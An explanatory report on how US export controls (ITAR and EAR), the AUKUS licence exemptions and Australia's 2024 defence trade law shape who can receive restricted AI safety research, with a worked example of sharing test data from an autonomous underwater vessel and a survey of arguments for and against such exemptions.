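# How defence technology-sharing pacts shape the spread of AI safety research

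## Export controls, alliance exemptions and AI safety research

An export control is a law that requires government permission before listed goods, software or knowledge go to foreign countries or persons. Defence technology-sharing pacts loosen these controls among allies, so that companies and government bodies covered by the pact can trade some military technology without a licence for each transfer. The main current example is AUKUS, the partnership of Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. AI safety research is work on making AI systems behave as intended (alignment), measuring what they can and will do (evaluation) and limiting their misuse (safeguards). Much of this research circulates freely in papers, but some does not because it concerns military systems, unreleased commercial models or capabilities that a hostile reader could use. Export controls and their exemptions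 can determine who has access to this restricted research.

### Two sets of US rules

The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover military items and knowledge about them, termed "technical data". The State Department runs the ITAR under the Arms Export Control Act and keeps the US Munitions List of controlled items (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Arms Transfer Restrictions and AUKUS Cooperation*, 2026). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover dual-use items (those with both civilian and military uses) and some less sensitive military ones. The EAR's term for controlled knowledge is "technology". The EAR do not cover items under the State Department's exclusive control.

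The ITAR are stricter than the EAR. Items on the Munitions List need a licence for nearly any destination unless an exemption applies. Under the EAR, the need for a licence depends on the item, destination, recipient and use. *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives four grounds on which BIS can require a licence. The first is that the item is on the Commerce Control List. The second is that the recipient is on the Entity List, BIS's register of people and organisations whose activities it considers contrary to US security or foreign policy. The third is a likely forbidden use, such as making weapons of mass destruction, in which case almost any item needs a licence, listed or not. The fourth is that an American person or firm is supporting such a use, even if no controlled item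 changes hands.

If any US agency controls the export of a method for testing a commercial chatbot, it is the Commerce Department. The State Department probably controls the export of a test report on an armed drone's targeting software.

### How knowledge becomes an export

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* defines exports under the EAR to include sending an item out of the country "in any manner", so emailing a controlled design abroad qualifies. Sharing controlled technology in conversation also qualifies, because the Bureau's *§ 734.15 Release* covers spoken or written exchanges of it with a foreign person, in the United States or abroad, as well as letting a foreign person inspect an item in a way that reveals it. Using a password or key to open up controlled technology for another person requires the same authorisation as sending it. The Code of Federal Regulations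 (2019) lists demonstrations and oral briefings as examples of exports that people may not recognise as such.

Releasing controlled knowledge to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export", which the law treats as an export to that person's home country. If an American engineer in a Boston laboratory sketches a controlled chip-making process for a French colleague on a temporary visa, that counts as an export to France, and it needs a licence if sending the process to France would need one. US citizens, permanent residents and people with protected status, such as refugees, do not count as foreign persons under this rule. Typical users of these licences include universities, high-technology research institutes and firms in the medical and computer sectors, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports*.

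The ITAR are also stricter than the EAR about nationality. According to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, only a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency counts under the EAR, while the ITAR cover every country where the person has held citizenship or holds permanent residency. Under the ITAR, showing a whiteboard sketch of a military design to an engineer who was born Chinese and became French at thirty is an export to both China and France. This difference matters a lot for AI research groups because they recruit worldwide.

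### The exclusions for public knowledge

Both the EAR and the ITAR exclude public information from control. The EAR's published-information exclusion covers anything openly available without restriction. It also covers a manuscript intended for publication when its author sends it to other researchers or to the organisers of open conferences. According to CustomsMobile's copy of the current text, the ITAR's similar category, the public domain, covers information available in bookshops, public libraries and patent offices, or at US conferences open to the public. It also includes anything the responsible government agency has approved for unlimited release.

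The fundamental-research exclusion also protects work that is not yet public. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* sets out the conditions. The work must be research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared widely. The researchers must intend to publish, and must not have accepted restrictions on the work for proprietary or national security reasons. The exclusion still applies if a sponsor reviews a draft solely to keep its own proprietary information from being disclosed, or if publication is delayed briefly to protect a patent. It covers only what the research produces, so any controlled technology that a company lends to the researchers stays controlled.

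The University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs* notes that the ITAR exclusion for fundamental research applies only to accredited institutions of higher learning in the United States, whereas the EAR exclusion can also cover research done elsewhere. Much AI safety research comes from companies, non-profit groups and government institutes, which can claim the exclusion under the EAR but not for work on a military item. For that work, they would have to publish first or get an agency's approval.

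Confidential test results usually fail these conditions. Suppose an outside evaluator examines an unreleased model under a non-disclosure agreement and finds that it can help a novice with a dangerous task. The developer wants the finding kept private for commercial reasons, and the evaluator may want the same for safety reasons. Once someone decides to keep research results restricted or proprietary, the technology or software in them becomes subject to the EAR. The University of California also warns its staff that a non-disclosure agreement covering export-controlled information may trigger a licence requirement even within fundamental research. The findings with the best reason for secrecy therefore lose the protection. A paper on the same model could keep it if the developer reviewed the paper only to remove its own secrets.

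Research that loses the fundamental research exclusion becomes subject to the EAR, but it does not necessarily need a licence. That depends on the item, destination, recipient and use. The controls cover only technical information. Marketing material and financial statements are not controlled, however confidential they are, according to Florida International University's *Controlled Information & Fundamental Research*. A one-line statement that a model passed its tests is arguably closer to those than to a design drawing. If the parties later lift every restriction on publication, the results qualify as fundamental research again.

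### Exemptions for allies

A licence exemption lets a defined group receive controlled items without a licence for each transfer. The exemptions that matter for defence pacts are from the ITAR, and Canada's came first. It lets exporters send certain unclassified military items without a licence to Canadian federal and provincial authorities and to registered Canadian persons. In April 1999 the State Department removed several categories of item from the exemption in response to what it called unauthorised exports and re-exports. That October the two governments announced that Canada would improve its export controls and the United States would revise its rules in return. Canada did so, and in 2001 State widened the exemption significantly. Passing a controlled item on to another recipient, known as retransfer, still needs State's prior approval, even when both parties are in Canada.

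US law now allows the president to exempt a further country only if it has made a binding agreement to maintain an export control regime "at least comparable" to the American one. The Congressional Research Service notes that this provision does not govern the Canadian exemption or the Defense Trade Cooperation Treaties with the United Kingdom and Australia, which came into force in 2012 and 2013 respectively. The treaties created approved communities of British and Australian users, who can receive certain commercial exports and transfer them among themselves without a licence, subject to rules on consignees, marking and record-keeping.

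AUKUS followed on 15 September 2021. Under Pillar 1, Australia is to receive nuclear-powered submarines. Pillar 2 covers the joint development of other advanced military technologies, including AI and autonomy. Since 2024 Australia and Britain have also had a much broader ITAR exemption, on the condition that they keep export controls comparable to those of the US.

Friendly states outside these arrangements have some other routes. The State Department can issue a single comprehensive authorisation for certain commercial ventures with NATO members, Japan or Sweden, and transfers under a cooperative armaments agreement with any government need no ITAR licence. But these routes cover only particular ventures and agreements, and do not create a standing community of users. The exemptions' effect on trade is also easy to overestimate. Jessica Lewis, then an assistant secretary of state, testified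 in May 2023 that the "vast majority" of US defence trade with Australia went through government-to-government sales, which the ITAR do not cover.

### A ladder of things shared

"Sharing safety research" can mean anything from posting a paper to handing over a complete AI system, and the law treats these very differently. The table ranks forms of sharing by how much they give the recipient. Its right-hand column shows how the EAR apply to civilian AI as of December 2026; the ITAR apply instead to military items.

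| Rung | Example | Position under the EAR |
|---|---|---|
| Papers and methods | A training technique, or the design of an evaluation | Outside the EAR once public, or when they meet the fundamental-research conditions |
| Test sets and tools | A bank of questions for models, or code that runs and scores tests | Outside if public; usually within if the maker keeps them private |
| Confidential results | A technical report on how well an unreleased model writes attack code | Usually within |
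| Access to an unreleased model | An outside tester sends questions to a model on the developer's servers | Not an export on BIS's long-held view, provided no code or controlled technology passes |
| Model weights | A copy of the learned numbers that make up the model | Within unless public, but with no entry of their own on the control list |

A paper tells outsiders how someone ran a test, and the test set lets them repeat it on another model. Access to the model in dispute lets them check it directly, which is why pre-release testing (evaluation by an outside body before the developer releases a model) depends on such access. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model without permission, study its inner workings and train away its safeguards, and no one can take the copy back.

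Export controls do not always become stricter as access to a model deepens. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), describes BIS advisory opinions on software hosted on US servers. Under these opinions, foreigners can use the software remotely without an export occurring, so long as they cannot download it and receive no code, licence key or controlled technology. A foreign tester could therefore question an unreleased model without triggering an export, while sending a technical report on the findings abroad might need a licence. BIS narrowed its wider position on remote computing in November 2026. It now requires a licence to send advanced chips to data centres that will supply large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including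 China. The rule concerns bulk computing, not questions put to a hosted model. Access to models became a separate dispute in June 2026, when the US issued an order on the models of the AI developer Anthropic.

BIS first controlled model weights in the AI Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule added entry 4E091 to the Commerce Control List, covering certain advanced closed-weight models, whose developers do not publish the weights. It also sorted countries into three tiers. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), the first tier would have been exempt from licensing, the second would have had a presumption of approval, and the third, which included China, would have had a presumption of denial. The rule would have favoured far more countries than AUKUS does, and for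 a technology more central to AI safety research.

BIS never enforced the rule. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. GAO, Congress's audit office, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule remained legally in effect and that the announcement of non-enforcement was itself a rule, which BIS should have submitted to Congress. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the original rule on 19 November 2026. This also removed entry 4E091, as the law firm Morrison Foerster confirms in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). Older accounts that list model weights as a controlled item are therefore out of date. However, BIS keeps its powers over end users and end uses,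 which can cover items that have no entry on the list.

An exemption from the ITAR therefore directly affects only some of what safety researchers share, chiefly work on military systems. Its indirect effects could be wider, and could either speed or restrict the sharing of AI safety research with non-members. Allies who can test military systems together may produce methods that they later publish for anyone to use. But they may also tighten their controls on everyone else in exchange for easier trade with Washington, as Canada did after 1999, which would make it harder for a researcher in Tokyo or Berlin to learn what colleagues in Canberra know.

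## How licence-free trade under AUKUS works and whom it leaves out

The AUKUS exemption is section 126.7 of the ITAR. It applies to military services and technical data as well as equipment, and covers most commercial defence trade among the three countries, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *Export control exemptions facilitate US defense and sensitive technology trade*. The State Department issued it as an interim rule that took effect on 1 September 2024 and made it final on 30 December 2025.

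### The conditions for a transfer without a licence

The sender and the recipient must each belong to one of three groups listed in eCFR's *Exemptions for defense trade and cooperation among Australia, the United Kingdom*, the US government's online copy of the regulation. US companies and other US persons qualify if they are registered with the State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls and eligible for licences. National government departments of all three countries qualify automatically. Everyone else in Australia or Britain, including universities and local governments, must become an authorised user, a body approved to receive items under the exemption.

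More than 700 Australian and British organisations had become authorised users by the time of the final rule, according to the Federal Register (2025). The governments vet applicants after they sign compliance terms. One commenter on the interim rule called this process burdensome, lengthy and inconsistent across the three countries. The State Department replied that it had already streamlined the process.

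Some AI safety organisations fit these groups more easily than others. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models, is part of a national department, so it could probably receive US military test data without enrolling. A British non-profit evaluator or an Australian university would have to enrol first, and a US non-profit would have to register with the State Department. The State Department told a commenter that any transaction involving a party outside the approved groups needs some other authorisation, so a project that joins an American firm, an Australian authorised user and a German institute cannot run entirely under § 126.7.

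The transfer must also be to or within the physical territory of the three countries. The exemption does not cover emailing controlled data to an Australian engineer while she is visiting Tokyo, although another ITAR provision might.

The value of the transfer, which exporters calculate per shipment, must stay below the amounts at which the law has traditionally required the State Department to notify Congress. The transfer also must not involve making significant military equipment abroad. Congress ended the notification requirement for exempt AUKUS transfers in its defence authorisation act for 2026, as the Congressional Research Service notes, but the value limits were still in the text of the regulation on 10 June 2026. These limits matter for sales of aircraft or missiles, but a set of test results would rarely come near them.

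The exemption reduces paperwork but does not eliminate it. Exporters must keep the records that the ITAR require for every exemption and tell recipients in writing that the item is under US control. They do not need the usual certificate in which the recipient of sensitive equipment promises not to pass it on, because authorised users already made that promise when they enrolled. The exemption also covers classified items if both sides follow their governments' security rules.

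The final rule kept most of the interim version. Its main addition is a second exemption for supporting the three countries' armed forces (DLA Piper, *Department of State publishes final rule finalizing AUKUS defense trade ITAR exemption*, 2026). Contractors working alongside those forces can now pass each other equipment that left the United States under an earlier approval, even outside the three countries. The final rule also states that British and Australian national departments qualify without appearing on the list of authorised users. Since September 2024, the State Department had given priority to every licence application for Australia and Britain. It now gives priority only to applications for exports that no exemption covers.

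### What the Excluded Technologies List keeps back

Some military items still need a licence even between AUKUS members. These items make up the Excluded Technologies List, a supplement to the State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2024) that refers to entries on the US Munitions List. None of the supplement's entries names artificial intelligence, machine learning or autonomy. Whether an AI system falls under the list depends on what it does or what it is part of.

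| Subject | What the list excludes | Consequence for AI work |
|---|---|---|
| Drones | Items under the Missile Technology Control Regime, an international agreement on missiles and long-range drones, with one exception for drone flight-control and vehicle-management systems | Some autonomy software can move without a licence |
| Uncrewed underwater vessels | Design and manufacturing knowledge about parts used only in classified payloads or classified methods of avoiding detection | Data on ordinary navigation software is usually eligible |
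| Underwater sensing | Certain acoustic systems and technical data directly related to them, classified or not | Test data for AI that identifies vessels by sound may need a licence |
| Intelligence electronics | Classified systems, with related classified data | Classified AI for analysing intercepted signals needs a licence |
| Cryptography and information security | Classified systems, with related classified data | Some classified cyber tools need a licence, but unclassified ones may not |
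| Chemical and biological agents | Listed agents and technical data directly related to them, classified or not | Some tests of whether a model can help make weapons could touch this entry |
| Nuclear weapons | Everything in the Munitions List's nuclear weapons category, with related data | The same applies to tests involving nuclear weapon design |
| Items in the Munitions List's miscellaneous category | Everything, unless State has specifically declared it eligible | A new kind of military AI that State puts there starts out excluded |

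The drone exception is the most favourable to AI research. The Munitions List entry it refers to covers drones that fly as a swarm, so the software that coordinates them is among the autonomy technology that allies can share most easily. In August 2024, State also removed the earlier draft's exclusion of source code in some categories and its general exclusion of manufacturing knowledge about uncrewed vessels. These changes made the exclusion list much less of an obstacle to joint work on autonomous systems.

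The entry on intelligence electronics is broader than its title. A temporary modification keeps software within the underlying Munitions List category, along with systems that "analyze and produce information from" the signals they collect. The State Department extended that modification in August 2026 for another two years. Much of what an AI model would do in an intelligence agency fits that description of signals analysis. The Excluded Technologies List covers such a system only if it is classified, but an evaluation of the system would often be classified as well.

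The State Department compared three months of licence requests for Australia and Britain with the list of excluded items and estimated that the list would block about 18% of them from using the exemption. It handled those requests in 16.6 days on average. The requests probably date from after the exemption began. If so, most were for items that were not on the list, perhaps because some recipients had not enrolled or some exporters kept applying for licences out of habit.

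Australia and Britain each have their own list of technologies excluded from licence-free trade, and the three countries' lists do not match. The US State Department says it is trying to align them, but that they will always differ because the underlying control lists differ. A British laboratory that replies to an American one with its own test data therefore has to check the British list, even if the American data arrived without a licence.

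### Employees with more than one nationality

Under the ITAR, an employee's past citizenships count as well as the latest one, so an authorised user with international staff needs a second exemption, § 126.18, before some employees can see what the firm has received.

§ 126.18(d) lets a company or agency share unclassified material with regular employees who are dual or third-country nationals. These employees must be nationals only of approved countries, which include NATO and EU members and Japan, and they normally sign a non-disclosure agreement. Employees with ties to other countries can sometimes qualify through a security clearance from the host government or screening by their employer.

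The AUKUS rules added § 126.18(e), which allows Australian and British citizens who also hold another nationality to receive classified items. They must work for an authorised user or a qualifying department and hold a clearance equivalent to US Secret or higher, granted by any of the three governments. They must also be in one of the three countries or serving in the armed forces of one. The provision applies even if the US bans arms exports to the country of their second nationality, because the State Department exempted it from those bans. An Australian citizen born in China who meets these conditions can therefore receive classified American data.

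Access to the material depends on the clearance. Foreign doctoral students and visiting researchers rarely have one, and many are not regular employees of the university where they work. They make up a large part of the AI research workforce, so even a university that becomes an authorised user may have to keep some of its own researchers away from the material.

### Passing material to non-members

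An authorised user who wants to send an American item to a non-member still needs the State Department's approval. The original exporter, the manufacturer or the recipient can ask for it. The Australian or British government may also require its own permission.

Several companies objected to this rule while State was drafting the exemption. They argued that Congress had required Australia and Britain to run export controls comparable to the American ones, so an Australian licence should be enough for a transfer from Australia to a third country. State answered that comparable controls stop illicit transfers, but each nation decides which countries should get a weapon or its design based on its own security and foreign policy. It added that without American control over retransfers, it would have to expand the Excluded Technologies List substantially, because US law forbids exempting some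 kinds of know-how if they could then leave the pact without a licence.

Licence-free trade within AUKUS therefore depends partly on strict controls on sharing outside it. This is the best evidence in the rulemaking that such exemptions can restrict sharing with outsiders, though the restriction itself is older than AUKUS. A Japanese laboratory needed the State Department's approval to receive American technical data from Australia before 2024, and it still does. But more of this data can now reach Australia quickly, so there is more that Japanese researchers may want and cannot get from their Australian colleagues without that approval.

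American control also extends to new products. Under the authorised-user terms, anything an Australian firm makes from technical data it received under the exemption remains subject to ITAR retransfer rules. Under what exporters call the "see-through rule", an item also stays controlled when someone builds it into a larger system. The State Department refused requests to drop this rule for AUKUS. An Australian evaluation report that reproduces American technical data would almost certainly need American approval before it went to Tokyo, though a general account of the testing method, with nothing specific to the military system, might not.

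State also turned down a commenter's proposal to make some of these retransfers easier through an open general licence, a standing permission for authorised users to send unclassified items to allied countries such as NATO members in support of AUKUS. In 2024 State said it might consider a similar idea in future, but it declined in the final rule, saying that Congress had meant to help trade among the members. State gave much the same answer when commenters asked it to include Canada. Canada kept its own older exemption and priority for licence applications, with a target of 30 days for exports under a government agreement and 45 days for others. Japan, South Korea and Germany do not have that priority.

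### What Australia changed to join

The State Department told Congress in August 2024 that Australia and Britain had met the condition of having export controls comparable to those of the United States. The condition covers intangible exports, including technical knowledge, as well as hardware, and Australia changed its law substantially to meet it.

Before then, Australian law controlled sending listed technology abroad but did not generally treat sharing it with a foreigner inside the country as an export. The Defence Trade Controls Amendment Act 2024 closed this gap with three new offences, which have applied since March 2025:

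- The first is supplying controlled technology to a foreign person in Australia without a permit. It is close to the American rule on deemed exports.
- The second covers passing on certain Australian goods or technology after they have left the country.
- The third covers helping foreign recipients with military items, for example by training them or giving technical advice.

All three offences carry a maximum penalty of ten years in prison. They apply to items on the Defence and Strategic Goods List, Australia's list of controlled military and dual-use technology. In return, the Act removed the permit requirement for most supplies to the United States and Britain.

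The Act lists 25 favoured countries, including Japan, Germany, South Korea, Canada and New Zealand, whose citizens and permanent residents can usually receive controlled technology in Australia without a permit. China is not on the list. The favoured countries have less freedom than AUKUS members, because sending controlled technology from Australia to Japan, for example, still generally requires a permit. A Japanese researcher in Melbourne can therefore usually receive technology without a permit, while sending the same technology to her former colleagues in Kyoto would generally require one.

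Universities had more to lose than defence firms, since many of their researchers are foreign and they had never needed permits for conversations on campus. The Act partly addresses this by exempting fundamental research, which it defines as basic or applied research whose results the researchers intend to make public or would ordinarily publish, provided no one has restricted disclosure for security or defence reasons. Commercial restrictions can end the American exclusion for such research, but the Act's definition does not mention them. Even so, research that a company plans to keep secret would still struggle to qualify as work that would ordinarily be published.

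A laboratory working on listed technology outside this exception now has to know the nationality of everyone with access to that technology. For instance, it needs a permit before a Chinese doctoral student joins a confidential project on controlled sonar. The State Department's 2024 rule records one commenter who supported the Act but expected more compliance work for Australian industry. Universities face the same compliance work and may find it simpler to leave some foreign researchers out of a project than to apply for permits.

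Most research on the safety of civilian AI should fall outside these rules, because it uses no listed technology or the researchers intend to publish it. The Act matters most for work on military autonomy, some areas of cyber security, and the chemistry or biology in tests for dangerous capabilities. In these areas, AUKUS did lead a member to put a new legal barrier between its researchers and some non-members, though the barrier is narrow and has a broad exemption for friendly countries.

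### The British licence and the easing of the EAR

Britain also created an open general licence for AUKUS trade in the other direction, which lets registered exporters send eligible items to approved recipients in Australia and the United States without applying each time. The licence depends on the same community of authorised users, which formally began on 2 September 2024, according to govdiff's *AUKUS* (2026), a copy of the British government's guidance.

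The Commerce Department made a parallel change to the EAR in April 2024. It removed the licence requirements for most dual-use items and less sensitive military items going to Australia and Britain, giving both countries close to the treatment Canada already had. This matters more than § 126.7 for AI safety research on commercial models, because those models fall under the EAR if they are export-controlled at all.

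The EAR easing is also simpler, because it applies by destination and recipients do not have to enrol as authorised users. It reduces the need for deemed-export licences for Australian and British employees in the United States. Like the ITAR exemption, however, it does not give recipients a general right to send controlled technology on to other countries.

### Pressure to widen the exemption in 2026

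Exporters did not use the exemption as much as the governments wanted. On 18 February 2026 senior Australian and American defence officials exchanged letters about this, covering AUKUS, a joint programme on guided weapons and other projects under agreements between the two governments. The Australian Department of Defence's *Utilising the AUKUS licence-free environment to support projects under AUKUS [and GWEO]*, a factsheet written with the US Department of War, says companies should use exemptions where they are available "rather than defaulting to licence applications".

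The letters do not change the law. The Office of Defence Industry Support's *Industry engagement update September 2026* (2026) repeated this to Australian firms seven months later, and still described the letters as encouragement to use the existing rules. They help research teams in practice because a cautious compliance officer who would have asked for a licence now has a written statement that both defence departments prefer the exemption. They do not help with retransfers to non-members.

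In June 2026 Representative Young Kim pushed in the same direction with *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Kim, 2026), which would require State to review the Excluded Technologies List every year for five years and then every three years. State had already promised annual reviews for the first five years, so this requirement would mainly make that promise legally binding. The amendment would also extend fast licensing to retransfers within and between the three AUKUS countries and Canada, but neither change would help Japan or Germany.

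Two other plans might help non-members. In autumn 2026 the State Department opened a review of the whole Munitions List, including its definitions and licence exemptions. According to a summary on PolicyRisk's *US, UK, Australia Simplify Defense Item Trade Exemptions* (2025), a web page that tracks related notices, the review aims to concentrate controls on the most sensitive items, remove others from the list and add new exemptions. Comments closed on 30 November 2026, so in early December this was still a proposal. Items that leave the Munitions List usually move to the EAR, where friendly countries face fewer licence requirements, so the review could do more for non-members than any change to AUKUS.

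The second plan is a general licence under the ITAR, which would approve certain transfers to trusted allies in advance. On 3 December 2026 Fleet White, the assistant secretary of state for political-military affairs, said State hoped to move on it soon (Brunnstrom, 2026, *US hopes to move soon on defense licensing mechanism for partners*, Reuters). In *ITAR general license* (2026), the Korea Daily described it as a way to free less sensitive items from case-by-case control, and expected it to help South Korea's defence and shipbuilding industries. The plan resembles the open general licence that State had declined to create a year earlier. State was still working out its form, and it would help safety researchers only if it covered technical data about AI systems as well as hardware and parts.

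### A worked example

Suppose a firm in Rhode Island builds an uncrewed underwater vessel for the US Navy and tests the AI that steers it. The firm wants to share the test data, which include records of the AI's failures and engineering notes on their causes. The data would travel in three steps.

The firm must first establish that the ITAR apply. The Munitions List covered some uncrewed underwater vessels that weigh more than 3,000 pounds and can operate autonomously for long periods, according to the Directorate of Defense Trade Controls' *U.S. Munitions List Final Rule* (2025). The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025) also created a licence exemption for certain activities involving such vessels. An interim rule narrowed these controls from 19 October 2026, according to the trade-law blog CM Trade Law, so a vessel that was on the list in September may now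 fall under the EAR. This example assumes that the vessel is still on the list and that the data are unclassified.

The Rhode Island firm needs no licence to send the data to a company in Adelaide. The firm is registered with the State Department, the company is an authorised user, the data go to Australian territory, their value is low, and the Excluded Technologies List does not cover ordinary navigation software for an uncrewed vessel. The firm keeps a record of the transfer. If the data also showed how well the AI recognised submarines with one of the excluded sonar systems, the firm would need a licence for that part. It could expect a decision within 45 days, or within 30 if the work came under an agreement between the governments.

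The Adelaide company next gives the data to an engineer who is a citizen of both Australia and France. Section 126.7 covers the company, and § 126.18(d) covers the engineer, so she needs no licence if she is a regular employee and meets the other conditions. Australian law does not block the transfer because she is an Australian citizen. If the data were classified, she would need a Secret clearance and the company would rely on § 126.18(e). A colleague with only Japanese citizenship could probably read the unclassified data on the same basis, since Japan is on the approved list for § 126.18(d) and among Australia's favoured countries.

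A laboratory in Japan then asks the Adelaide company for a copy, to check whether its own vessel's AI fails in the same way. The company needs the State Department's approval, because the data would leave both the territory and the group of users that § 126.7 covers. It probably needs an Australian permit too. The target times for AUKUS licences do not apply to this request. The Japanese laboratory could instead ask the Rhode Island firm to apply for a licence to export directly, or the governments could bring the work under a cooperative armaments agreement, which has its own exemption. The company could also describe the kinds of failure it found without the vessel's technical details, and that version might not need a licence. The Japanese team would then know what to look for, but they would have to run their own tests to see whether their vessel has the fault.

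## Four views of what the pacts do to safety research

Whether AUKUS helps or hurts the Japanese laboratory in that example is open to dispute, and so is the effect of such exemptions on AI safety research generally. Some people expect them to speed up sharing, others expect them to restrict it, and others think some of the work ought to stay restricted. One can also argue that the pacts hardly matter. Most people who make these arguments were writing about defence technology or university science in general rather than AI safety research, and not all of their arguments apply to it.

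### Exemptions speed up sharing

The first argument for exemptions is that licensing delays exports. Tom Corben, a research fellow at the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, told a webinar in July 2025 that the AUKUS exemptions had sped up exports that sometimes took months to license, according to Export Compliance Daily's *AUKUS Nations Should Exempt More Tech From Trade Controls, Researcher Says*. But he complained that the governments had not gone far enough, because the Excluded Technologies List, which he called "an exemption from the exemption", covered many of the technologies that the partners most wanted to share. He added that the controls can determine whether an Australian technician may even look at a piece of equipment. Such restrictions matter for safety work because engineers cannot find faults in systems they are not allowed to see.

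Corben had set out the argument at length in August 2024 in *AUKUS enablers?*, written with William Greenwalt, a former Pentagon official who helped write many of the current US laws on arms exports. They estimated that the reforms would free about 70% of Australian–American defence trade by volume and 80% by value. They thought the rest included much of the newest technology, which would leave a free-trade zone that was "AUKUS by country, but not by technology". The allies would find it easier to trade older equipment but would still struggle to develop anything new together. Greenwalt went further in a comment in the United States Studies Centre's *AUKUS ITAR changes not much help for Pillar II tech*, saying that Pillar 2 would be "impossible to execute" under the reforms, apart from purely military systems from specialist contractors.

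The State Department estimates that the list blocks about 18% of licence requests. Greenwalt and Corben's figures are close to this, so the two sides disagree mainly about what such figures mean. Past requests reflect what companies already trade, so they provide little evidence about joint AI projects that nobody started because the licence looked too hard to get.

Greenwalt and Corben wanted to shorten the list, have all three countries jointly run a single vetting system for authorised users, and apply a "strong presumption of sharing" to Pillar 2 technologies that fall under the Missile Technology Control Regime. In a joint statement on the US Department of War's website, the three countries' defence ministers have since supported "expeditious and practical steps" to narrow the list.

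Advocates also expect cooperation to become a habit. Greenwalt and Corben mention trials of AI and autonomy, and a common algorithm that the three countries developed to process their maritime and aerial surveillance data. If three armed forces rely on one algorithm, they need tests that all of them accept. A pact could plausibly produce safety research this way, and its members could later publish the methods.

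Exemptions can also grow. Fleet White, the State Department official who announced plans for a general licence in December 2026, said the exemption for Australia and Britain had started as something similar, Brunnstrom reported. On this account, a non-member such as South Korea could start with licence-free trade in a few lower-risk items and gain broader access later.

None of these people was talking about AI safety research, but the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield does apply the idea of an allied club to advanced AI. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), he proposes that the United States and its allies work with companies to jointly train the most capable models at heavily guarded sites. He argues that this could be safer, more legitimate and less prone to misuse than a project run by a single company or country. He also suggests that cooperation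 among allied safety institutes could grow into an international agency that shares the benefits of AI and checks that countries follow safety rules. Countries without an approved system of regulation could not import advanced chips, so even this plan would restrict countries outside the club while encouraging openness within it.

The people who write most directly about safety testing want a different kind of exemption. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, argue that licensing can delay tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, because many of the best specialists are foreign. They ask for a narrow exemption for such tests, open to approved organisations and to foreign experts from low-risk countries. A transfer would qualify because of its purpose, so a Swiss expert could benefit as much as a British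 one. Their argument supports exemptions in principle but gives little support to AUKUS as it stands, because the ITAR's existing exemptions for allies leave out information about biological agents.

### Exemptions raise barriers to everyone else

The best-known objection came from Chennupati Jagadish, the president of the Australian Academy of Science, in November 2023. Australia had just published a draft of the law it passed in 2024 to qualify for the exemption. Jagadish said the draft expanded Australia's backyard to include the United States and Britain but "raises the fence" for others, according to Breaking Defense's *Proposed Australian export law meant to help AUKUS sharing* (2023). Nobody in his own research group came from either country, so he expected to need permits for everything it did. He said its members would have to work in private in case they accidentally revealed something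 with a military use, and could no longer discuss unpublished problems freely at international conferences.

The *Joint submission to the inquiry into the Defence Trade Controls Amendment Bill* (2024), from the Australian Academy of Science and the academy of technological sciences (ATSE), reports that overseas students made up 62% of postgraduate research students in information technology and 65% in engineering. Americans and Britons accounted for only 3% of student visa applications for postgraduate research. An exemption for the US and UK would therefore not cover most of the foreigners in an Australian computing laboratory, while the new offences could apply to nearly all of them.

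The academies worried even more about self-censorship. As they read the bill, some offences did not require intent, and an honest and reasonable mistake would be no defence. A researcher who was unsure whether the law covered her work might drop a foreign partner or stay quiet at a conference. Official statistics would not show the loss, because nobody would have refused her a permit.

The Group of Eight's *Go8 submission to Senate Inquiry into Defence Trade Controls Amendment Bill 2023* (2024), from Australia's leading research universities, cited anecdotal reports that researchers in fields such as cryptography might already be considering pulling back because they could not tell whether the government would restrict their results on national security grounds. It also noted that, under the draft bill, an Australian university could in some circumstances pass controlled goods without a permit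 to an American university's team with an Indian member, but would need a permit to give the same goods to a similar team of its own.

Australia's Group of Eight universities strongly supported licence-free trade with the United States and Britain under AUKUS, but asked that Australian researchers face no tighter limits on work with other countries than American and British researchers do. Universities Australia, which represents the wider sector, said it would help the government deliver AUKUS as long as this did not come at the expense of research with other partners.

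Greenwalt is also on this side of the argument. He told Breaking Defense that Australia had adopted the American system "lock, stock and barrel", and predicted that any contact with defence work would "taint" a company's technology by bringing it under permanent controls. Leading companies in fields such as autonomy would then have to choose between purely defence and purely commercial work. If he is right, the people testing military AI could lose access to some of the best commercial engineers, even within the pact. His position is consistent, because he wants a broader exemption and thinks Australia gave up too much for the current one.

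The most alarming of these predictions were about drafts of the bill. The University of Sydney (2023) expected "significant consequences" if the government did not adopt a broad definition of fundamental research. The government then added an exemption for such research. Jagadish welcomed it in the Australian Academy of Science's *Proposed changes to Defence Bill strike a better balance* (2024), saying it would reassure scientists that they would not break the law by speaking at a conference or teaching a doctoral student. The objection still applies to work that researchers do not plan to publish, such as confidential AI evaluations involving listed technology, and to researchers who remain cautious whatever the law allows.

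These critics were defending science in general and hardly mentioned AI safety. Kevin Rudd, then Australia's ambassador to Washington, mentioned AI at the dinner where Jagadish spoke. According to the Australian Academy of Science's *Are Australia’s international scientific collaborations at risk* (2023), he expected normal collaboration in the sciences closest to AI to become "harder and harder". But he attributed this to the rivalry between the United States and China, which would have the same effect without AUKUS.

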